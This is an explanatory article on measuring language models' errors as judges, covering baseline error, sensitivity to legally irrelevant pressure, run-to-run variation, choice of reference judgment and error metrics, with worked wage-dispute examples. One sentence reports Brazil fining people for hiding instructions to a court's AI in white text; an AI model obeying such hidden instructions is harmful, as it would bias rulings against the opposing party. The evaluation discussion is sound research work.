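# Baseline Error and Sensitivity to Context in Language Models' Judicial Decisions

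## Two different ways a language model can fail as a judge

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. If it is given the papers of a legal dispute and asked to decide it, it will usually produce an outcome and reasons that read like a judgment. The outcome can be wrong on the facts and law alone. It can also change when someone adds material that a judge is legally required to ignore, such as a tally of angry comments on a video site.

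An extra-legal factor is a feature of a case or its setting that the applicable law does not allow to affect the outcome. In a wage dispute, for example, the contract, the hours worked and the statutory minimum wage are relevant, but public anger at the employer is an extra-legal factor because it does not change what the employer owes. Which factors are extra-legal depends on the branch of law. Many criminal courts may consider remorse when they set a sentence, but remorse has no bearing on a claim for unpaid overtime.

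### Present use in courts and arbitration

Judges who use AI mostly use it for tasks that support a decision. A team at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and legal research was the most common purpose. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that only 1.8% (about two judges) used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% (about five) to "inform decisions".

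The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, have gone much further in using a language model in everyday casework. Their system went live on 28 June 2024, and by June 2026 judges had used it in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts the written reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project, worries that fluent supporting reasons could make a judge less likely to correct an initial mistake, though he says the evidence for this is still insufficient.

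A language model already proposes outcomes in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The program summarises the submissions, the parties and a human arbitrator check the summary, and the program then drafts a proposed award. The human arbitrator reviews the draft and can revise it before it becomes final (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026). In March 2026, the association added a Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

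Official policy in England and Wales leaves the decision with the judge. On 9 October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary committed in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) to adopting AI to support judicial decision-making, not to replace it. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case".

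Human review reduces the harm a bad draft can do but doesn't eliminate it. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) doubt that a judge who checks a model's work can catch everything, and they expect parties and their lawyers to word submissions to get a favourable assessment from the model. According to Cuarto Poder's *Los jueces y la IA*, Brazil has fined people for a cruder tactic, hiding instructions to a court's AI in white text.

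The output under test may be a verdict, a criminal sentence or a sum of money. Engel and colleagues asked models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom-of-assembly cases. According to Báo Mới's *Nhìn từ mô hình AI góp phần tự động hóa hệ thống*, Chinese judges and prosecutors consult Xiao Baogong, a prediction system that suggests punishments based on judgments in similar cases and may not be a language model. In 2025, a Mexican federal court used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to calculate a guarantee. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) had models set compensation in Chinese labour disputes with and without public opinion in the prompt. Money is the easiest output to reason about, because the difference between two awards is itself an amount.

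### Baseline error, context sensitivity and run-to-run variation

To measure error, an evaluator first needs a reference judgment, the decision the evaluator treats as correct. The evaluator also needs two versions of the case. The neutral condition contains the facts and the law but no emotive or public pressure. The pressure condition adds emotive or public material and changes nothing else.

*Baseline error* is a model's average decision in the neutral condition minus the reference judgment. It is positive when the average award is too high and negative when it is too low.

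*Context sensitivity* is how far a model's decisions move when the evaluator adds legally irrelevant emotive or public material and changes nothing else. For a single case, the evaluator measures it as the context shift, which is the average decision with this material minus the average decision without it. Some researchers have tested for this movement and found none. UChicago News reported that Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described experiments in which models ignored sympathy for a defendant that swayed human judges at the margins.

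*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between a model's answers when someone submits the same prompt again. Most systems pick each word partly by chance, so some variation is normal. Turning off this randomness does not reliably remove the variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found in 2025 that leading models still gave unstable answers to identical legal questions under deterministic settings, and Xie and colleagues cite this result as a risk to judicial consistency.

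These quantities fit together in one equation. Write R for the reference judgment, N for the model's average decision in the neutral condition, P for its average decision under pressure, and X for one particular answer under pressure. Then

X − R = (N − R) + (P − N) + (X − P)

or, in words,

error under pressure = baseline error + context shift + run-to-run variation.

The equation holds for any numbers because N and P each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. It assumes nothing about why the model's decision changed. Over many runs the last term averages to zero, so the average error under pressure is the baseline error plus the context shift.

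The same arithmetic works for verdicts if the evaluator codes "liable" as 1 and "not liable" as 0. Suppose the correct verdict is "liable", and a model returns it in 90% of neutral runs and 70% of runs under pressure. The baseline error is −0.10 and the context shift is −0.20. If a single run under pressure returns "not liable", its error is −1, and the −0.70 left after subtracting the baseline error and context shift is run-to-run variation. Someone who compared only that run with one correct neutral run might attribute the whole reversal to the pressure.

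An evaluator can't observe N and P directly and has to estimate them by repeating each prompt and averaging. With few repetitions, the estimated context shift includes some run-to-run variation. A model that gives the same decision each time it sees a prompt may still change that decision when the file changes. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) provides evidence of this from approval decisions under written policies, not from a court. Two models, Luna and Haiku, each decided 34 requests twice without seeing any past cases, and each gave the same decision both times on 32 of them. When the experimenters then showed them past cases with recorded outcomes, decisions on those 32 requests moved towards the recorded outcome by 28.1 percentage points for Luna and 31.2 for Haiku.

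The paper acknowledges that two matching answers are weak evidence that a request was not borderline. Another test therefore used requests that Luna had decided the same way all six times, and the effect was still 27.2 points (95% interval 17.4 to 37.0). This shows that low run-to-run variation and low sensitivity to context are separate properties. It is not evidence of improper influence, because it may be proper for a decision-maker to consider past outcomes.

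### Three models and one correct award

Suppose a worker sues for unpaid wages and the correct award is 50,000 yuan. Three imaginary models decide the case many times in each condition. Their average results, in yuan, are below.

| Model | Neutral award | Award under pressure | Baseline error | Context shift | Average error under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 61,000 | +10,000 | +1,000 | +11,000 |
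| B | 51,000 | 66,000 | +1,000 | +15,000 | +16,000 |
| C | 40,000 | 50,000 | −10,000 | +10,000 | 0 |

Each of the three models does best on a different test. An evaluator who ran only the neutral version would choose B, whose award is 1,000 yuan from the correct amount. One who measured only how much the award changed between versions would choose A. One who ran only the version with public pressure would choose C and report that it made no error.

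C gets a perfect score because its two errors happen to cancel. The model undervalues the claim by 10,000 yuan, and the public material pushes the award up by the same amount. Without that material, the worker would receive 40,000 yuan on the same facts and lose a fifth of what the law provides. If a campaign on the employer's side pushed C equally far in the other direction, the award would fall to 30,000. An evaluator who added the sizes of the two errors and ignored their signs would also be wrong, reporting an error of 20,000 under pressure when the average error is zero. Evaluators need to keep the signs when they add the errors, and to report each error separately as well as the total.

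A and B both award too much under pressure, but they need different remedies. The natural remedy for A is calibration, which means estimating its consistent error on cases with known answers and subtracting it. Taking 10,000 yuan off A's awards gives 50,000 in the neutral condition and 51,000 under pressure. Calibration does little for B. Subtracting its baseline error of 1,000 leaves an award of 65,000 under pressure, and subtracting 16,000 to correct the pressured award would cut the neutral award to 35,000. B needs a way to keep irrelevant material from affecting its decisions, such as a clerk who removes the material from the file before the model receives it, or further training on paired versions of cases.

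C needs both corrections, but either one alone would make it look worse to an evaluator who tests only under pressure. Adding 10,000 yuan to correct its baseline raises the award under pressure from 50,000 to 60,000 yuan, while removing the public material lowers it to 40,000.

Calibration works only if the error is roughly the same from case to case, which an example with one case cannot show. If A awarded 10,000 too much in this dispute and 10,000 too little in the next, no single correction would work for both. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares ratings by models and by people on a five-point scale, describes the same problem outside law. It treats consistent differences as correctable by calibration, but random error as not easily resolved. The models rated safety and relevance only about 0.2 to 0.4 of a point too high on average, but their agreement with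 the human ratings was so poor and uncertain that correcting the average would not have been enough.

Asking the model the same question several times and taking the average, or the majority verdict, reduces run-to-run variation. If the runs are independent, averaging 25 of them cuts the typical size of the variation to a fifth. Averaging does not correct A's overvaluation or B's response to public anger, because both shift the average itself.

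### What each measurement requires

Calculating baseline error requires a reference judgment, which is often hard to obtain. Engel and colleagues used the actual rulings of the human rights court. A model whose training text included published rulings could repeat them from memory, so the main analysis relied on two models whose training data ended before the 13 test cases.

Measuring context sensitivity requires only two versions of the same case. The reference judgment cancels out, since the error under pressure minus the error in the neutral condition is (P − R) − (N − R) = P − N. Lawyers who disagree about the correct award can therefore still agree on how far a model moved. Suppose an appeal court holds that the correct award in the wage dispute was 60,000 yuan, not 50,000. Model A's baseline error falls from 10,000 to zero, while B goes from nearly right to 9,000 too low and C from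 10,000 too low to 20,000 too low. Their context shifts remain 1,000, 15,000 and 10,000.

An evaluator can therefore test for context sensitivity on invented cases that no court has decided. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) adapts short case descriptions from earlier research on people to test whether a victim's apparent virtue, or the prestige of a company or an occupation, sways a model's judgments. The researchers changed names, settings and figures so that models could not just recognise the material. They also compared the effects with human results to judge whether a model is more or less biased than people, not to determine the correct decision in each case.

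A small context shift is not evidence of accuracy. A program that awarded 10,000 yuan in every wage dispute, for example, would have a context shift of zero. The paired comparison also depends on a legal judgement that the added material should carry no weight. If the law did allow a court to consider that material, a change in the award could be a sign of responsiveness, which is a model's readiness to change its decision when a legally relevant fact, rule or argument changes. A model whose award stayed the same might then be the one in error.

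## Choosing the correct judgment to compare with

Evaluators usually compare a model's judgment with the court's decision, the result that legal doctrine requires, or the average answer from a group of judges who decide the same case. These can differ, so a model's baseline error depends on which one the evaluator picks. Suppose a court awarded 58,000 yuan for unpaid wages, the contract and statute give 50,000, and a group of judges averages 54,000. A model that awards 54,000 is then 4,000 too low compared with the court's decision, 4,000 too high compared with doctrine, and exactly right compared with the judges' average.

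### The court's actual decision

A court's own decision is free to obtain and has an authority that a researcher's answer lacks. Courts have also published enough judgments for an evaluator to test a model on thousands of disputes. If the model's task is to predict rulings, the court's decision is the right reference even if it is flawed, because a client who asks whether to sue wants to know what the court will do.

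The court's actual judgment is a weaker reference for a model that has to decide the case itself. The outcome may depend on which judge sat, and *The Judge Variable* (2025) tries to model this by training specialist models on the judgments of identified judges and a generalist model on similar cases from many judges. Suppose that 60 of every 100 judges would find for the worker in a given case, and that the court assigns judges at random. A model that always finds for the worker will match the court 60% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing which judge sat. The evaluator would record an error rate of 40%, all of it due to the assignment of judges.

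Courts may also respond to the pressures that a model is supposed to ignore. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described courts as responding directly or indirectly to political and social pressures, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, though its account of the lecture cites no study on the point. There is experimental evidence that a defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics can sway real judges. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) varied a weak precedent and the defendant's characteristics, and gave each judge one of the four combinations. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Public anger could plausibly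 sway judges too, but that is an inference, because the experiment tested a different kind of pressure.

If public anger raised the court's award from the lawful 50,000 yuan to 58,000, a model that awards 50,000 in the neutral condition appears to be 8,000 too low, only because it was not exposed to the anger that moved the court. If the evaluator then describes the same anger in the model's file and the model also awards 58,000, the measured error falls to zero, and a context shift of 8,000 yuan looks like a gain in accuracy. Xie and colleagues used court awards as the reference in their labour disputes, so this could have affected their results. An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing disputes that attracted no publicity when the court decided them.

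A separate problem is that the judge writes up the facts in a published judgment after reaching a decision. A judge who has found for the employer has good reason to set out the facts that support this and say little about the rest. A model that reads this version sees facts that already favour the outcome, so it will probably look more accurate than it would with the parties' original papers.

Written reasons can also omit what influenced the judge. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' reasons focused on the precedent and other legal and policy considerations and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Someone who reconstructed the case from those reasons would include the precedent, which had no detectable effect, and leave out the defendant's characteristics, which had one. It is better to reconstruct a case from the claim, the defence and the evidence as they stood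 before the ruling. If only the judgment survives, a lawyer who doesn't know the result can rewrite the facts, but can't restore what the judge left out.

Published judgments may also be in the model's training data. Engel and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose training ended before the test cases. Memorisation makes baseline error look smaller than it is. It can also make context sensitivity look smaller, since a recalled outcome need not depend on what else is in the file.

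Public test sets have the same weakness. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks that anyone can download. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51%. Because the tasks may have been in the models' training data, these scores alone can't show how much a model reasoned and how much it remembered.

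A new examination avoids this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. They developed their system on five past examinations, with fairly satisfactory results, then gave the models the new one under the same conditions as human candidates. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. Some of the gap between the past and new results could be due to memorised answers, or to the team having chosen the methods that worked best on the past examinations.

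An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorised a case can change a decisive fact so that the correct outcome reverses. For instance, the worker in a wage claim might file after the legal deadline. If the model still returns the published result, it is either recalling the case or failing to apply the law, and the evaluator has little reason to trust its original score.

### The answer that doctrine dictates

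Legal doctrine is the body of rules and tests laid down by statutes and earlier decisions. When doctrine gives only one answer to a case, an evaluator can derive the reference judgment from it without a court ruling on that case. The evaluator can therefore use an invented case, which has no publicity, no judge's version of the facts and no published outcome that the model could have memorized. However, it can be hard to know whether doctrine gives only one answer.

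Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used a reference of this kind in *Silicon Formalism*. They tested language models by repeating an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which 61 US federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious but realistic car accident case. The accident involved two states, Kansas and Nebraska, and the judges had to say which state's law applied.

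The correct answer depended on which state the court was in. Wyoming follows a rule, *lex loci delicti*, that applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota uses a standard, the "most significant relationship" test, under which the judge weighs the connections with each state. Klerman and Spamann assumed that in this case the standard required the law of the state where both parties lived. The correct answers were therefore:

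| Court | Accident | Home of both parties | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Klerman and Spamann wrote each of these four cases in two versions, one with a more sympathetic plaintiff and one with a more sympathetic defendant. Each judge saw only one of the eight versions.

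The judges followed the law in 52% of their decisions and GPT-5 did so in 100%, according to the Czech technology magazine Computertrends. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50% each.

In this design, a decision-maker can score near 50% either by guessing or by consistently applying the wrong test, so an evaluator needs the score for each row. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed French account of the paper, compares the judges' score to coin-tossing. But a program that always applied the law of the accident state would also score 50%, because it would be right in both Wyoming rows of the table and wrong in both South Dakota rows. One that always chose Kansas would also be right in two of the four rows. The judges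 did show a habit of this sort. In a summary of their experiment that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann note that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota standard tended to apply the accident-state rule instead.

The choice of measure matters for sympathy too. The French account reports no statistically significant difference, for GPT-5 or for the judges, between how often decisions followed the law when the plaintiff was sympathetic and when the defendant was. GPT-5 was right in all eight versions, so sympathy can't have changed its verdicts. But for anyone who scores below 100%, this comparison can miss a real effect, because gains and losses in accuracy can cancel. Sympathy for the plaintiff should push decisions towards the law that gives the plaintiff more money, which is the correct law in some versions and the wrong one in others.

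Such a comparison would hide a pattern in the judges' results by averaging over it. In Wyoming, every judge followed the law when a Kansas accident was paired with a sympathetic defendant or a Nebraska accident with a sympathetic plaintiff. All the Wyoming departures from the law came from the two opposite pairings. With about eight judges per version, this could easily be chance, and Klerman and Spamann found no bias towards the more sympathetic party. It is safer to measure how often the decision-maker chose the law that favours the sympathetic side.

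Sympathy did not affect GPT-5's decisions, which agrees with an earlier result. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that professional judges and law students had decided in an experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The students behaved the same way, while sympathy influenced the professional judges. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

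### Were the judges wrong or using their discretion?

Posner and Saran caution that the 52% does not prove carelessness. A standard leaves the judge some discretion, and a judge may depart from its most obvious reading to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. If so, some of the decisions they counted as errors were lawful, and the reference judgment was too narrow.

The experiment partly tests whether discretion explains the judges' departures from the law. Discretion could excuse departures in South Dakota, but the Wyoming rule leaves the judge nothing to weigh. If discretion were the main explanation, the judges should have followed the law almost always in Wyoming and much less often in South Dakota. They followed it more often in Wyoming, but they still made mistakes there, and the difference between the states was not statistically significant. In their 2021 draft, Klerman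 and Spamann claimed fairly strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the journal version (2022) they claimed "at best weak evidence". With only about 30 judges in each state, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

The judges' choices are also hard to explain by discretion alone. Klerman and Spamann found some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, and they report in their draft that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap damages. Wanting to compensate the injured person may be humane, but the Wyoming rule gives a judge no authority to act on that preference when choosing between two states' laws.

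The correct judgment is harder to identify in South Dakota. A judge there who chose the law of the accident state may have weighed the connections and found that the accident mattered most, which would be a defensible use of the standard. Another judge may have reached the same decision by applying the older rule out of habit. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge a related limitation of the experiment, which is that the form of the law changes together with its content. Wyoming has a rule that points to the accident state, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the parties' home state. Judges who simply prefer the law of the accident state would therefore appear to follow rules more faithfully than standards.

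The caveat therefore matters in South Dakota but very little in Wyoming. GPT-5's perfect score in Wyoming measures agreement with the law, whereas its score in South Dakota measures agreement with Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law, which is probably the best reading, though a competent judge could hold another. A fair report would give the results for the two states separately.

GPT-5 may also have seen the experiment during training. The draft dates from January 2021, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. An invented case protects against memorisation only until someone publishes it. Exposure alone apparently doesn't produce correct answers, since GPT-4.1 and the Llama models could have seen the same draft and did much worse. Moving the accident to two other states and rewriting the facts would be an easy way to check for memorisation.

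A deeper objection is that people may not want a judge to follow doctrine strictly. Posner and Saran call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while the human participants balanced the two.

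A model's error measured against doctrine therefore depends partly on what the prompt asks for. A model told to "reach a fair result" and then marked against a strict rule may score poorly because it followed the prompt. Katz and Zamir also found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would decide, so the prompt should ask for a prediction if the reference is a court's actual ruling, and for a decision according to law if the reference is doctrine.

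### The average of a panel of judges

Some decisions have no single doctrinal answer. A criminal statute may allow any prison sentence from four to sixteen years without making one length the correct one. For such cases, an evaluator can give the same file to many judges and use their average sentence for comparison. The comparison then doesn't depend on which judge happened to hear the case. If the case is fictional, this also removes the influence of publicity and of the court's own version of the facts.

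*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study listed by the University of Haifa, did this with 123 retired judges and two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers asked versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence the same offenders, using three kinds of prompt: a bare request, a request with worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and all the models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges themselves did.

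The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the "correct" sentence, and they call the average a conservative benchmark. They then argue that models which beat the judges on this benchmark are closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this doesn't follow. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they are on average 2.4 years away from it. A model that always imposes 10 years is only 2 years away, so it beats the judges. But if the correct sentence is 6 years, which is plausible since one of the judges chose it, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of only 2.8.

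The comparison also mixes baseline error with variation. Judges who disagree must lie some distance from their own average. A model that always gives the same answer has no such scatter, so it can be closer to the judges' average than they are, even if it is consistently too harsh. In the example, the model's baseline error against the panel is +2 years, and an evaluator should report it separately from the spread.

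The average sentence given by 123 judges is a precise estimate of what such judges would do, but it is not necessarily correct. Its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, is about one eleventh of the spread between individual sentences. More judges would make the estimate more precise but would not remove an error they share. If judges in general punish a certain offence too lightly, or let an irrelevant trait of the victim affect their sentences, the average will contain the same error. Retired judges may also have an older sentencing practice in mind. Comparing a model with the panel average therefore shows whether it is harsher or more lenient than these judges. To decide whether the judges were right, one has to check the statute and any binding guidelines.

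Averages work badly for verdicts. If six out of ten judges would acquit and four would impose ten years, the average is four years, a sentence that none of them supports. The evaluator should first ask the judges about guilt, report the share on each side, and average the sentences only when guilt is settled.

A panel can also mark complete written judgments, as the official examining committee did in the Polish examination. This is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model to do the marking. Karp and colleagues found that their models' marks often differed from the committee's. A model's marks therefore can't replace the panel's until evaluators have compared the two on a sample.

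### Contested appeals

In some appeals, competent judges read the same law and facts and disagree about who should win. The majority's decision binds the parties, but that doesn't make the dissent a mistake in the way that applying the wrong state's law in Wyoming is a mistake. An evaluator who counts the majority's outcome as correct will mark a model wrong for agreeing with a dissenting judge. Asking a panel doesn't settle who should win either, because a 55 to 45 split only shows how much the panel disagrees.

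For these cases, the evaluator should leave the baseline error blank and test only stability, which doesn't require a reference judgment. The evaluator checks whether the model gives the same outcome when it receives the same appeal again, and whether adding irrelevant material changes that outcome. The first check needs only repeated runs, which the next section explains.

Stability is less clearly valuable here than in an easy case. If a model finds for the same side in all of 100 runs, that does not show that the appeal was one-sided, and it may obscure how close the question was. Katz and Zamir designed their method for cases with no demonstrably correct answer. They found far less variation in the models than in people, and they discuss both the benefits and the drawbacks of this. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said he would rather have a person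 than a language model settle a close call, because people can then dispute the choice.

When the disagreement is limited, the evaluator can use a range as the reference. Suppose one reading of a contract gives a worker 40,000 yuan, another gives 60,000, and no serious argument supports any other figure. An award of 75,000 is wrong on both readings, by at least 15,000 yuan. The evaluator can't score an award of 60,000 unless a higher court settles the question.

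### Matching the reference to the case

The choice of reference judgment should depend on what the law leaves open and on the model's task. Evaluators should make this choice before seeing the model's answers, because afterward they could easily pick the reference that gives the better score.

| Type of case or task | Reference judgment | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The law gives one answer | The doctrinal answer, which several lawyers derive independently | If the lawyers disagree, treat the case as contested |
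| The law gives a range, as in sentencing | The average of a panel, with the spread of its decisions | Call the result distance from the panel, and check the panel against binding guidelines |
| The model has to predict a court's ruling | The court's actual decision | Use papers from before the ruling and a model whose training ended before it |
| The law supports more than one outcome | None, or a range that all sides accept | Report stability only |

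When a model is asked to decide a case rather than predict the ruling, the court's actual decision can still help as a comparison, provided that an independent lawyer who hasn't seen the ruling reaches the same result. If the two differ, the evaluator should find out why before counting either as correct.

Many disputes belong in more than one row. In a claim for unpaid wages and for distress at work, the wages may follow from the hours and the contract, while the law leaves the sum for distress to the judge. If the evaluator compares only the total with a single reference, a model could get the wages wrong and still match the reference because of an opposite error in the sum for distress. The evaluator should ask the model for each amount separately, then compare the wages with the doctrinal figure and the sum for distress with a panel.

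## Measuring error when no pressure is present

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference judgment, measuring baseline error takes five steps:

1. Fix the neutral prompt, the model version and the settings before seeing any answers.
2. Submit each case several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. Average the answers to each case.
4. Subtract the reference judgment from each average.
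5. Report the direction of the errors and their size separately.

Suppose the correct award in a wage dispute is 50,000 yuan, and five runs of the same prompt produce awards of 52,000, 54,000, 55,000, 58,000 and 61,000. The average is 56,000, so the estimated baseline error is +6,000 yuan, or +12%. An evaluator who ran the prompt only once could have reported an error as low as +2,000 yuan or as high as +11,000 yuan.

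### Choosing the neutral prompt

Even a prompt with no emotive material depends on choices such as whether to tell the model that it is a judge, how to order the facts, and whether to include the statutes. The baseline error shows how well the model applies the overtime statute if the prompt contains it, but also includes any failure to remember the statute if the prompt leaves it out. An evaluator should choose the version that matches the intended use, so a system that retrieves statutes for the model needs a test with the statutes included.

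The order of evidence and requests for an interim opinion can influence human judges. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that similar procedural features also affected GPT-5.2, though more weakly, and that changing the prompt did not reliably remove the effect.

The parties' arguments are harder to keep neutral. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, reject a baseline without arguments because a court has to hear both sides, but someone then has to draft those arguments. In their experiment, four language models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 hard cases, and 20 model configurations decided the cases. Although the researchers assigned the sides at random, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the deciding model. If one side's argument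 in a neutral prompt is better drafted than the other's, the evaluator could mistake its effect on the decision for baseline error.

Details with no legal meaning can also change a model's answer. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) tested models on a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, in which millions of dollars depended on whether a wife's first or second divorce filing marked the end of the marriage. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave option A a probability of 91% whether A stood for the first filing or the second. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but its probability of immediately choosing the second filing rose from 18% to 49% when the researchers swapped the spouses' first names.

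*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, each worded in nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine wordings. This overstates how much answers would vary with a well-drafted prompt, because some wordings were convoluted, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, though, the answers were unanimous for only 33% of items. Both studies used models that are now old.

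An evaluator can't detect sensitivity to wording by repeating one prompt. Two models might each find for the worker half of the time. The first decides at random on every run, while the second always finds for the worker under half of the possible wordings and always for the employer under the rest. If the evaluator repeats a single prompt, the first model's decisions will vary, but the second model will give the same decision every time.

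*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng et al., 2026) measured how much models' judgments vary between identical calls and with the prompt's wording. The models compared two answers to general questions and did not make legal decisions. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. When the researchers lowered it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the probability that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, but the part of the disagreement that came from the prompt's wording rose from about 1 to 5 percentage points. A low temperature can therefore make a model more repeatable but also more dependent on the wording.

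*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison on general benchmarks, points to the same conclusion. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable models, but when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, it changed its verdict on 19% of items in one benchmark and 37% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable but changed its verdict on only 4% and 2%.

Averaging a model's awards over several neutral wordings reduces the error introduced by any one wording. A lawyer should confirm that the wordings contain the same law and facts. Suppose a model's average award varies between acceptable wordings with a standard deviation of 6,000 yuan, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 10,000 yuan. Forty runs of a single wording estimate the model's overall average with a standard error of about 6,200 yuan, because repeating a wording does not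 reduce the error that wording introduces. Five runs of each of eight wordings use the same number of calls and reduce the standard error to about 2,600 yuan.

The evaluator should report both the average error and how much the error varies between prompt wordings. Picking the wording with the smallest error after seeing the results would make the model look more accurate than it is likely to be on new cases. If a court will use one fixed prompt, the error under that prompt matters most, and the results for other wordings show how much that error could change if the prompt is later edited.

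### Direction and size

Suppose a model's baseline errors in three disputes are +40%, −40% and 0%. Their mean is zero, so the model has no overall tendency to award too much or too little, but two of the three awards are badly wrong. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is (40 + 40 + 0) / 3, or about 27%.

The size of the errors alone can also mislead. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases, gives an invented example in which the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The absolute error is 50 months for each group, so comparing absolute errors shows no difference, even though the model gives women twice the sentence it gives men. The mean signed error over both groups is zero, so the evaluator has to report the signed error for each group separately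 to reveal the problem.

Averaging percentage errors can also mislead. An award can't be negative, so its relative error can't fall below −100%, but the error has no upper limit. If the correct award in two disputes is 50,000 yuan and the model awards 100,000 in one and 25,000 in the other, the relative errors are +100% and −50%. Their mean is +25%, even though the model doubled one award and halved the other.

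The log ratio, which is the logarithm of the model's award divided by the reference judgment, removes this asymmetry. In base 2, doubling an award scores +1 and halving it scores −1, so the mean is zero. This makes the log ratio the better measure of whether a model tends to scale awards up or down. However, the ordinary mean of +25% correctly measures the error in the total payment, since the two employers together pay 125,000 yuan when they owe 100,000.

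The median, the middle value when the errors are in order, is useful when a few awards are extreme. Take five disputes with relative errors of −20%, −10%, −10%, 0 and +300%:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean relative error | +52% |
| Mean absolute error | 68% |
| Median relative error | −10% |
| Mean log ratio, converted back to a percentage | +21% |

One award causes most of the difference between the mean and median errors. The median error of −10% shows that the model usually awards slightly too little, but it would be the same if the largest error were +3,000%. An evaluator who reports the median should therefore also report the mean and the worst errors.

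### Awards of zero

Many claims fail, so the correct award is often zero. The relative error is then undefined, and a log ratio is undefined if either the award or the reference is zero. Researchers commonly add a small constant before taking logarithms. Hu and colleagues add one to prison sentences in months when they test whether a defendant's characteristics change the sentence.

For monetary awards, the choice of constant can determine the result. Suppose the model awards nothing when the correct award is 50,000 yuan. If the evaluator adds 1 yuan to both figures, the model's award appears to be 1/50,001 of the correct amount. If the evaluator adds 1,000 yuan instead, the same award appears to be 1/51 of the correct amount.

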